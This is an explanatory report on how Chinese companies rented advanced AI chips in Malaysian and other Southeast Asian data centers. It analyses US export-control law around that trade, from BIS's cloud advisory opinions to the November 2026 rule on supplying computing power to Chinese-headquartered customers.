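# Renting restricted AI chips in Southeast Asia: lawful access, prohibited access and how enforcement can tell them apart

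## How renting computing power abroad works, and why in Southeast Asia

Compute rental means paying to use chips that someone else owns and operates, usually over a network. Most websites run on rented machines. Much AI work does too, because the chips that train and run large AI models are expensive and a serious project needs hundreds or thousands of them at once. A company that rents can start within weeks and stop renting when the work is done.

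Chinese companies have had a further reason to rent, because it lets them use the most advanced AI chips without importing them. Since October 2022, exporters have needed an American license to send those chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency in charge, committed to a presumption of denial for such licenses in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, for The Straits Times of Singapore, that Chinese companies turned to data centers in Southeast Asia where the hardware could legally operate. The main locations are Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

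American law generally allowed this until 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule began to require a license for supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS presented the rule, in the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), as a way to stop companies from getting around its limits on shipments by using data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current official term for AI, under an executive order.)

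### One rental from start to finish

In an invented but ordinary case, a company in Hangzhou, China, wants to train a language model on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Nvidia has released much faster chips since the H100 came out in 2022, but people in the industry still measure computing power in H100s.

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro mounts eight of the chips in one machine and adds ordinary processors, memory, storage and network cards. The Hangzhou job therefore needs 128 servers. Each draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so together they draw up to about 1.3 megawatts, plus power for cooling.

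The operator is the firm that buys the servers and will run them. Suppose it sends them to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. There it connects them with a very fast internal network, because training splits one large calculation across all the chips and they must constantly exchange partial results. A thousand H100s, each in a different office, would be nearly useless for training.

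The operator often leases a hall from a landlord, who supplies the electricity, cooling and guards and typically charges by the amount of power the operator reserves. There may also be a reseller between the operator and the customer, which takes the whole cluster on a long contract and rents it out again in its own name. Nvidia may know the server maker and the first buyer, the landlord knows the operator, and the operator knows the reseller. The Hangzhou company can be three or four contracts away from Nvidia, and nobody along the chain needs to know all the others for the business to work.

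The tenant, the customer that uses the computing power, receives a set of network addresses and login keys. Its engineers upload their program and training text. Fifteen trillion tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure such text, take up about 60 terabytes and take roughly 13 hours to upload over a 10-gigabit line. As the program runs, it periodically saves a copy of the partly trained model in case a machine fails. Running 1,024 chips for 90 days uses 2.2 million chip-hours. For comparison, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, on a variant of the H100 with slower networking.

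The tenant's engineers download the trained model as a file and erase their data from the servers. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on a pocket-sized drive. The chips stay in the data center, and the operator rents the servers to someone else.

After training a model, a company still needs chips to answer its users' questions, which the industry calls inference. The questions travel from China to Johor and the answers travel back. Such a rental has no natural end date, so the tenant may rent for years.

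### What the operator can see

Operators sell computing power in several forms, and the form largely decides how much they can learn about the work on their machines.

| Form of service | Who owns the chips | What the tenant controls | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | The tenant | Everything inside its own racks | Electricity use, deliveries, visitors, and the volume of traffic if the landlord provides the line |
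| Bare servers | The operator | Whole machines, down to the operating system | Which machines run and when, their power draw and temperature, the volume of traffic |
| Managed cloud | The operator | Its programs and data, on top of software that the operator runs | All of that, plus the number of chips per job, how long each job runs and how much data it stores |
| Access to a finished model | The operator or the model's developer | Only the questions it sends | Every question and every answer |

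An operator that rents out bare servers gives the tenant control of them but can still measure how heavily they are used. A thousand linked chips running at nearly full load for seven weeks look like training, while a load that rises every morning and falls after midnight looks like a service answering the public. The operator can't tell from these patterns exactly what is being computed, because a long climate simulation could produce much the same curve as training a language model. The tenant can also encrypt both its disks and its connection.

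The operator of a managed cloud can see more of what customers do, because its own software starts their jobs and stores their files. An administrator could in principle read the data too, but contracts commonly forbid it because a customer's model may be its most valuable trade secret. The H100 also has a mode called confidential computing, in which the hardware blocks outside access to the chip's memory and encrypts data travelling between the chip and the server's main processor. Nvidia designed this mode to shut out even the person who runs the machine.

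A supplier sees the most when it sells access to a finished model, because every request passes through its system in readable form. But the tenant controls no chips and cannot train its own model on them, though it can collect the answers and use them as training material elsewhere, which is a separate dispute. Companies that train large models usually want bare servers or something close to them, because they tune the software to the hardware to save time and money. The operator can therefore usually see little of the jobs that worry American officials most.

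In colocation, unlike the other forms, the tenant owns the machines, so someone must deliver advanced chips to it. If the tenant is Chinese, that delivery needs an American license even when the machines go to Malaysia and stay there. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, restates the older law, under which the license requirement depends on where the company, or the ultimate parent at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Hangzhou firm counts as Chinese for this purpose.

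### The vocabulary of export control

BIS writes its rules into the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items that serve both civilian and military purposes. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR also cover certain foreign products made with American technology or equipment, so an H100 made in Taiwan is still "subject to the EAR". The version of the rule for advanced chips applies to destinations worldwide, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

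The regulations attach to movements of an item, and there are separate names for these:

- An **export** is an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in the definition that *When Is an Export Not an Export*, a guide for exporters, repeats from the EAR.
- A **re-export**, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016), is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. Goods that only pass through a country on the way count as going to their final destination.
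- An **in-country transfer** is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016).

If Supermicro ships the 128 servers from California to Johor, that is an export to Malaysia, even if they pass through Singapore. If the operator later trucks them to Thailand, that is a re-export. If it sells them to a neighbor in Johor, that is an in-country transfer, even if the servers stay where they are.

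The end user is the party abroad that receives the item and ultimately uses it, not a freight agent or other go-between. The end use is the purpose the item serves. Both are usually clear for a shipment of machine tools, but they are harder to identify for a rented chip, because the operator receives it and the tenant uses it. The whole trade depends on whether giving a Hangzhou company a login legally changes the end user of the chips. Until November 2026, the usual answer was no.

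A license is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular transaction. BIS can require one because of the item's destination, recipient or intended use, and it can attach conditions. Some conditions already concern people who use the chips from another country. In a January 2026 rule for certain advanced chips, BIS required applicants to list remote end users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them. The company receiving the chips must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

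BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster notes that for export-control purposes, China includes Hong Kong. Macau has a separate entry, but the rules on AI chips treat it the same way.

The Entity List restricts who can receive controlled items. This published list names parties to whom exporters may not send such items without a license, and a company can be listed wherever it is headquartered. On 24 November 2026, the United States added the Singapore company Megaspeed International and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, Mustaffa reported.

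Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the control list, and computers or servers that contain them fall under 4A090. A single H100 and an eight-chip H100 server are therefore listed under different entries, but largely the same controls apply to both.

### How regulators measure a chip

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses a figure called total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is

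TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The industry counts this as two operations, so multiplying MacTOPS by two gives the figure on a data sheet, trillions of operations per second. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers in the calculation.

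The fastest version of the H100 has a data sheet speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a score of about 15,800. At 8 bits the speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives nearly the same score, 15,832. The formula includes the bit length so that a chip maker cannot change the score much by quoting the chip's speed on shorter numbers. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

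Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 also lists a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips certain numbers that the programmer has set to zero. TPP uses the "dense" speed, with no skipping, so calculating it from the advertised figure gives twice the correct value.

3A090 covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as some slower chips with high performance for their area. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. License applicants add up the TPP of every chip in an installation, according to the filing instructions on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade regulations. The 1,024 chips in the Hangzhou example have a total TPP of about 16.2 million. The November 2026 rule also uses this sum, with a threshold of 12 million.

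Total processing performance (TPP) is a deliberately crude measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the chip entry in 2023 partly to simplify the calculation, after exporters complained that hardly anyone could follow it. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, although it is in essence an H100 with more and faster memory and runs large models noticeably faster. In January 2026, BIS opened some chips below 21,000 TPP to case-by-case licensing for China itself, and gave the H200 as an example of a chip under that threshold. The newest generations score far higher and remained excluded.

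### Why Southeast Asia

U.S. export rules explain much of the choice of Southeast Asia. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its license requirement for advanced chips from China and Macau to dozens of other countries, those in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 apart from a few close partners. The extension covered Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar, as well as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand. An operator in one of those last four countries could import H100s without a license, provided that neither it nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. This lasted until the November 2026 rule, which imposed a license requirement on the four countries and Brazil because BIS judged the risk of chips being diverted to unauthorized users or places unacceptable.

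License-free import cannot be the whole explanation, since Japan and most of Europe had it too. Southeast Asia combined it with proximity to China and cheaper land and electricity. Europe is farther away, and Japan, though closer to much of China than Malaysia is, has expensive land and electricity.

Singapore had long been the region's data center hub, with dense connections to undersea cables, but it is a small island that imports nearly all of its fuel. Its government stopped approving new data centers in 2019, and when it resumed in 2022 it allowed only small, selected amounts of new capacity. Johor, across the strait, had flat, cheap land within sight of Singapore, and Peninsular Malaysia's grid had spare electricity, so developers went there.

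Closeness to China matters more for answering users' questions with a model than for training one. Johor is about 2,600 kilometers from Shenzhen. Light in a glass fiber covers that distance in 13 milliseconds, so a question and its answer spend at least 26 milliseconds in transit. The real delay is longer because cables bend and equipment adds time, but a person chatting with a model will hardly notice it. A training run could proceed just as well in Norway, because once the data has arrived, the heavy traffic stays inside the building. Even for training, a Chinese engineering team benefits from Malaysia and Singapore sharing Beijing's time zone and being only a few hours away by plane.

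Spare electricity, one of these attractions, is now running short. The research firm BMI expects new data centers in Johor to need about 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2031, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). That would be 18 percent of Peninsular Malaysia's supply, up from 6 percent in 2026, and the extra demand would use more than nine-tenths of the growth in generation. BMI thinks substations and transmission lines may reach capacity before power plants do. The national utility plans to spend 43 billion ringgit on the grid, but large projects take five to ten years. Malaysia now asks developers of new data centers to show that they have their own power and water before they connect.

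### How large Malaysia's sector is

Malaysia's investment and trade minister, Johari Ghani, told reporters on 4 November 2026 that the country has 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, Mustaffa reported. Both figures need some care. The 117 are approved projects, and only 55 of them are in operation, according to Tan (2026), *US chip curbs could reshape Malaysia's data centre growth*, in The Business Times.

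The 23,500 megawatts cannot describe present consumption, because the energy ministry puts Malaysia's entire electricity demand at 22,500 megawatts in 2027, with data centers taking 11 percent of power use, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). This suggests that data centers will draw about 2,500 megawatts in 2027, or about a tenth of the 23,500. The estimate is rough because it applies a share of consumption to a figure for demand, but it is consistent with the latest actual reading. Data centers' share of national power consumption reached a record 9.3 percent in the second week of August, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026).

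So 23,500 megawatts is the most the projects could draw if developers built and filled all of them. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank, whom Tan quotes, use a smaller figure of 12,300 megawatts, which counts only the capacity for which developers have secured electricity. Even that may overstate what will be built. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that operators sign up for large amounts of power ahead of demand to lock in the price, because the profit they hope for can outweigh the penalty for unused power.

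The investment figures also describe plans. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority counted RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data center and cloud investment approved in the first nine months of 2026, across 86 projects. That was 35.2 percent of approved investment in the whole economy, which The Star's *Malaysia records RM350.4bil approved investments in 9M26, up 20.7%* (2026) put at RM350.4 billion, up 20.7 percent on a year earlier. Contract awards for building data centers in Malaysia, which are a step closer to actual spending, reached a record RM18.2 billion in 2026, according to official statistics that Tan cites.

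None of this measures how much computing power Chinese companies rent. Most clients of the builders that Kenanga follows are American cloud companies, including Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. Many Malaysian data centers also do work that has little to do with training AI models, such as running social media and online shops. A restricted tenant wouldn't stand out in the electricity figures either. The Hangzhou company's 1,024 chips would draw 1.3 megawatts, about 0.05% of the roughly 2,500 megawatts that data centers may draw in 2027.

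## Why renting was lawful while buying was not

Until November 2026 the Hangzhou company could rent 1,024 H100s in Johor without an American license, while its own Malaysian subsidiary needed one to buy a single chip. The difference follows from what the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) regulate. The argument that renting was lawful has three steps:

1. The EAR govern the movement of items, meaning goods, software and technology, to a new country, user or use.
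2. An operator that supplies computing power sends none of these items to its customer.
3. Supplying computing power is therefore not an export, re-export or in-country transfer to the customer, and it needs no license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself made the core of this argument in letters it wrote years before anyone trained large language models on rented chips.

### The advisory opinions on cloud computing

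An advisory opinion is a letter in which BIS explains how the EAR apply to facts described in a request. In October 2008, BIS received a request about cloud computing and about grid computing, which pools the power of many scattered machines. BIS (2009) replied that the EAR did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

In the same letter, BIS said that neither the provider nor a foreign customer is the exporter when the customer downloads the results of its computation. The EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, which rules out a customer abroad, and BIS did not treat the provider as the exporter because the customer got the main benefit of the download. For the Hangzhou company, the results are the trained model it rents the chips to produce. BIS also wrote that a provider had no duty to ask about a customer's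 nationality, since the service itself lay outside the EAR.

Lawyers noticed early that BIS required little of cloud providers. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) noted that BIS had issued two opinions on the cloud, which covered only a few scenarios and put the burden of compliance on the user.

BIS extended this reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). The request concerned online shops whose customers run a program on the seller's server and never download it. BIS answered that foreign government customers could use encryption software this way, even if an exporter would need a license to send them a copy. The customer sends data to the server and gets processed data back, while the software stays on the server. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, thought this opinion, the third in the series, completed the explanation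 of how providers could serve customers abroad without export authorization.

One passage of the 2014 letter closely resembles the arrangement in Johor. BIS considered a case in which a seller had lawfully exported software to a private company abroad, and the company used it to run a cloud storefront. BIS wrote that no re-export took place if government customers used that copy over the network. In both cases, a permitted operator holds a controlled item in a foreign country, and a customer who would have needed a license to receive it uses it remotely.

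BIS had asked whether an item reached the customer, and in a rental none did. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected to the 2014 opinion because the customer gets the same benefit either way. A foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses the program exactly as if it were on the hard drive at home. This is an objection to the policy, and it is even stronger for AI chips, because they are controlled for their computing power.

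A better legal objection is that the facts have changed. The 2009 request described customers whose jobs ran on a shifting pool of machines and a provider that could not see what they were running. BIS warned that different facts might bring different obligations. A Chinese developer that rents 128 specific servers for 90 days fits that description poorly.

The difference would have mattered even in 2009 under a license exception called APP. It let exporters ship certain computers without an individual license, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get access to them, either in person or over a network. BIS wrote that this condition still applied if a computer's new owner used it to sell a service outside the EAR. The agency dropped the condition only where customers drew on many machines at once and nobody could tell which machine a given person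 was using. The condition would still have applied to bare servers, because each user can be matched to a machine.

BIS could already restrict remote use of a machine in 2009 by attaching a condition to its export license. The H100s that went to independent operators in Malaysia before November 2026 needed no license, so no such condition applied to them.

### Using a chip without receiving it

The claim that nothing passes to the customer is easier to defend for exports and re-exports, where an item has to cross a border, than for in-country transfers, which need only a change of end user or end use. If a login makes the Hangzhou company the new end user of the chips, the operator has transferred them within Malaysia to a Chinese company and needed a license to do so.

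The defense rests on the definition of an end user, who must both receive the item and use it. The tenant uses the chips, but the operator received them and still has them. On this view, a tenant is like a hospital that sends blood samples to a laboratory and benefits from the laboratory's machines without becoming their end user. The end use also stays the same if it is described as renting out computing power.

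One could also describe the end use as training a model for a company in Hangzhou, in which case the end use changes with every new tenant. The EAR did not specify which description was right. BIS has written a rule about control for certain spacecraft. An American who transfers control of one to a foreign national has made an export, even if the spacecraft stays in the same orbit. BIS had no such rule for computers.

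Law firms considered the question settled. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concluded from the two opinions that, before the November rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the hardware would need a license. According to Wiley Rein, the agency did not treat letting foreigners use software on an American server as an export, so long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

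### Why the Malaysian subsidiary could not buy

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, the license requirement depended mainly on where the chips were going. A Chinese company could easily avoid it by setting up a subsidiary in a country without restrictions and having the chips delivered there. BIS therefore added a test based on the buyer's headquarters in a rule published in October 2023. From 17 November 2023, a supplier needed a license to send advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China.

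The buyer's own location made no difference, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) later confirmed. The review policy was also less favorable to Chinese-owned buyers. When a license was required for a destination outside Macau and Group D:5, BIS presumed approval unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a Group D:5 country.

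Combined with the cloud opinions, this had the odd result that the need for a license depended on who owned the servers, and Chinese companies and their suppliers built a business on it. Under either form of ownership, the same 128 servers could sit in Johor, run a program for engineers in Hangzhou and send the trained model back. The supplier needed a license to deliver the servers if the developer's subsidiary owned them, but neither the delivery nor the rental required one if an independent Malaysian operator owned them and sold time on them.

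An operator can cut off a tenant overnight, and a tenant, unlike a buyer, can't move the chips elsewhere. But renting provides the same computing power as owning the chips while the contract lasts.

### What a tenant still could not do

Some rentals were forbidden even under the old law. One limit comes from section 744.6 of the EAR, which regulates what "US persons" do, whether or not any item moves. US persons include American citizens wherever they live, American companies and those companies' foreign branches. BIS explained in 2009 that US persons needed a license for any service they knew would directly assist work on missiles in certain countries, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, and that selling computing power counted as such a service. BIS has since extended section 744.6 to support for the military-intelligence services of China and several other countries.

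This limit applies to American people and companies wherever they work. An American cloud company in Johor had to refuse a customer that it knew was training a model to design missiles for a country on that list, and so did an American engineer on a Malaysian operator's staff. A Malaysian operator with no American employees was outside section 744.6, but other provisions could still stop its supplier. Anyone shipping the chips needed a license if they knew at the time that the chips would serve a weapons program or a military-intelligence agency, even in a country where shipments to ordinary buyers needed none.

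The Entity List restricts who may receive items. If computing power is a service and no item passes to the customer, a listing does not by itself stop the listed company from renting. It does stop an operator from sending that company a server or controlled software. A license for the hardware could add restrictions. Under its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires customer screening that covers remote users whom the EAR's end-user rules prohibit. Separate Treasury Department sanctions can forbid services as well as goods, and BIS told the 2008 inquirer to check them.

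Finally, an operator could become subject to the EAR again by sending the customer software or technology along with the computing power. An article in the National Law Review gave the example of cloud platforms that transmit software to the user's computer to run faster, sometimes without the user knowing. Manuals and technical advice can also count as exports of technology if they are not public. Few of these transfers would need a license in an ordinary rental, since most software and know-how is either published or lightly controlled. But an operator whose engineers spend weeks helping a Chinese tenant with a large cluster would be wise to check whether it needs one.

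### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to extend licensing to the overseas data centers in its last days. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted buyers and close partners. BIS would have judged each application by the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient accepted. Operators in Malaysia would have needed permission to build large clusters, and BIS could have set conditions on who used them.

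The rule also created the first control on trained models. It covered the unpublished weights, or trained parameters, of advanced models above a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. The Hangzhou run would have been less than a tenth of that, since 2.2 million chip-hours at the H100's full 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second comes to about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. Even if BIS had enforced the rule, the company could have downloaded its model without triggering this control.

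Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to prepare, but days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not remove the text from the regulations until November 2026, so for a year and a half the EAR contained a worldwide license requirement that the government had said it would not enforce.

This caused confusion about buying. When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it moved the 2023 headquarters test for the most powerful chips out of its old section and into the new worldwide requirement. The agency then announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, which left unclear whether it would still enforce the headquarters test. If not, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy H100s freely. BIS answered only on 31 May 2026, when it wrote in the guidance already mentioned that the test had applied continuously since November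 2023 because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) described the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

BIS was less strict with companies already running such chips. "Until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using, storing or servicing them. BIS did not define "bona fide", and its statement leaves open whether the original deliveries were lawful.

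### The Remote Access Security Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) directly addresses renting. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers. The 2018 act lets the government control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, and certain activities of US persons. The bill would add a third power, over "the remote access of items" by a foreign person.

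Under the bill's definition of remote access, a foreign person must use a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, to reach an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. The access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Negligence is a low standard, but the bill does not change the standard of proof for criminal cases.

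The bill is broader than the problem that prompted it. It reaches beyond chips, China and data centers abroad, so BIS could use it to regulate a Chinese company's rental of servers in Virginia, where nobody has exported anything. The bill gives the government power to regulate foreign entities' remote access to controlled items, but no rental would need a license under it until BIS wrote a rule. BIS would have to keep the responsible committees informed of planned rules but would not need their approval. Some summaries make the bill sound more drastic, including Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), which described it as prohibiting such access without a license.

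The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House bill was still in that committee in August.

The argument that BIS needed the new power begins with the agency's own letters. If providing computing capacity is outside the EAR, then to regulate it, either BIS would have to change its reading of "export" or Congress would have to change the statute. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reported that the recent chip controls had highlighted what many saw as a gap in the agency's authority, and that this helped the bill pass the House.

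The counterargument is that BIS can regulate shipments of the chips instead of remote access to them. The 2018 statute plainly covers shipments, and BIS has long required licenses for shipments based on what the recipient will do with the goods. In November 2026 it issued a rule that requires a license to send chips to a data center if the sender knows the data center will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rental itself is still not an export. Wiley Rein similarly observed that the rule does not on its face entirely overturn the agency's earlier position, though it narrows it considerably.

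This works well for chips that have not left the factory, but less well for those already in Johor. If an operator takes on a large Chinese tenant for the first time, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can call that a change of end use and therefore an in-country transfer. That reading is debatable but not absurd. An operator that keeps a Chinese tenant it had before the rule is a harder case, because no chip moves and neither the user nor the use is new. BIS gave such operators 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". It undoubtedly has authority over future shipments, so its choice of threat suggests that it may be less sure of its authority over chips already installed. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a license for the continuing access.

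### Were some past rentals already unlawful?

In the November rule, BIS also claimed that some earlier data center deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access had already been unlawful. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, suppliers could face civil penalties under the 2018 statute of up to twice the value of the transaction. If the 128 servers in the example cost $40 million, the fine could be as much as $80 million.

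BIS could use the wording of the headquarters test to argue that some sales to rental operators needed a license. Its summary of the 2023 rule referred to items "destined to" a company with Chinese headquarters, which suggests delivery. But in January 2025 BIS described the same controls as covering transactions conducted "on behalf of" such companies, and its 2026 guidance and the preamble to the November rule both refer to items "for" them. If an operator buys servers only because a Chinese developer has ordered a cluster, chosen the equipment and signed a contract for its whole working life, BIS could argue that the operator is buying them for that developer, even if the developer never owns them. On that reading, the supplier needed a license from November 2023 onward.

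This reading of "for" has limits. If the word covered everyone who ever benefits from a chip, every cloud company with one Chinese customer would have needed a license for its hardware, even though BIS had told providers that they did not need to ask where their customers came from. "For" can sensibly cover a cluster built to order for one Chinese company, but hardly a 90-day rental of servers that the operator had bought earlier to rent to any customer.

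The government's descriptions of the November rule also fit poorly with a broad claim that past rentals were unlawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not already cover the same conduct. Its press release described "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had been exploiting for years, and a loophole is normally a way of staying within the law.

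None of these phrases would decide a case. A press release is not a legal interpretation of a regulation, and a congressman's choice of word matters even less. The House vote is also weak evidence, since members may vote to confirm a power that an agency already has. The advisory opinions are a stronger defense, because American courts are reluctant to let an agency punish conduct that its rules did not clearly forbid. An operator accused of renting to a Chinese company in 2024 could produce two letters in which BIS had explained why such a service was not an export. BIS would answer that it wrote the letters to other people about other facts, and that neither concerned a chip bought for a Chinese company.

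That answer seems persuasive to me only for the narrow group of deals in which the Chinese customer was behind the purchase from the start. It is unclear when a court will decide the question. Congress exempted export control rules from most of the statute that companies normally use to challenge an agency's decisions, so the question may first reach a court when BIS tries to fine someone.

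## What the November 2026 rule prohibits

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers and operators have had to follow two new Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) license requirements that affect the rental trade. One applies worldwide and depends on what a data center will do with the chips. The other applies to chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A shipment can need a license under both requirements, one or neither.

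### The data center requirement

BIS put the worldwide requirement in a new section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), 744.24. A supplier needs a license when all of these conditions hold:

1. The item is an advanced AI chip, a server that contains such chips, or associated software or technology.
2. The supplier exports the item, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country.
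3. The supplier knows at the time that the item is for a data center that provides "significant" computing power, meaning more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP).
4. The data center provides that computing power to or for companies with their own or their ultimate parent's headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China.

Morrison Foerster notes that the rule covers the chip entry 3A090, the server entry 4A090 and related items such as encryption equipment that also meets the chip criteria. Many servers encrypt data, so without this addition a supplier might have argued that they belonged under another entry. The only part of 3A090 that BIS left out is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip.

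The rule requires a license to supply the chips, and renting out a chip is not in itself a supply. Press accounts often miss this distinction. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the rule treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, which would have reversed the old advisory opinions outright. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) places the affected data centers in countries under an American arms embargo, but BIS's wording covers data centers "wherever located". Only the customer's headquarters, or its parent's, has to be in such a country, so the rule can apply to a data center in Johor, Tokyo or Oslo.

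If Supermicro sells 128 servers to an operator in Tokyo knowing that the Hangzhou company will rent them, Supermicro needs a license. It doesn't need one if the operator plans to serve Japanese carmakers and nothing suggests otherwise, even if the operator changes its plans a year later. The operator is then responsible for complying with the license requirement.

BIS wrote that access can be "direct or indirect", so putting a Singapore reseller between the operator and the Hangzhou company does not remove the requirement. The requirement applies whether the customer trains a model or only runs one. If a Chinese developer rents 1,000 H100s in Singapore to answer questions from Indonesian users, the developer is the customer, and the requirement applies even though none of the users are in China. If a Singapore company downloads a free Chinese model and runs it for its own local customers,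 the requirement does not apply, because the Chinese developer gets no computing power.

A Singapore company that sells a model's answers to firms in China is harder to classify. Each question briefly uses the chips, which might count as indirect access. But the Chinese firms do not control the machines and cannot train their own models on them.

BIS also restricted the de minimis rule, which normally exempts a foreign-made product from the EAR if controlled American parts account for only a small share of its value, usually no more than 25 percent. Morrison Foerster explains that re-exporters cannot rely on this exemption if there is knowledge of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain. In that case, if a Thai company builds American AI servers into a prefabricated data center with its own cooling and power supply, the servers remain subject to the EAR, however much the rest of the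 building is worth.

### Chips already installed

Suppliers had delivered many thousands of chips to the region before the rule existed, so BIS can no longer stop those shipments. BIS dealt separately with operators that already had Chinese customers and those that take them on after the rule.

If a data center starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies after it has received the chips, BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a license, on the theory that the use of the chips has changed. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the party holding the chips took no part in the original purchase, as when a company bought its servers second-hand.

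An operator can also exceed the threshold by expanding. If it was renting 600 H100s to Chinese customers on 18 November, with a combined TPP of 9.5 million, it was below the threshold. Increasing that to 900 H100s in January would raise the total to 14.2 million, so the operator would need a license before adding the additional 300.

Operators that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The grace period lets them continue an existing service but does not cover new deliveries. A 90-day rental that began on 1 November would end in January, before the deadline. An operator with a three-year contract would have to get a license, cut its Chinese customers back to the threshold, or drop them. If it ignores the deadline, it risks the restrictions on future exports that BIS has threatened.

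How much an operator fears that threat depends on its plans. An operator with a data hall full of new chips and a customer who has paid for three years could go a long time without buying more, although it would still need to replace machines that fail. An expanding operator can hardly risk losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The deadline may also affect Chinese companies that run their own chips abroad. In the May 2026 guidance, BIS told "bona fide" data center operators that they could keep using installed chips until further notice, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance gave no timeline. A Malaysian subsidiary that runs 1,000 H100s for its parent in Hangzhou is providing significant computing power to a Chinese company. On a plain reading of the November rule, it too must get a license by 17 February.

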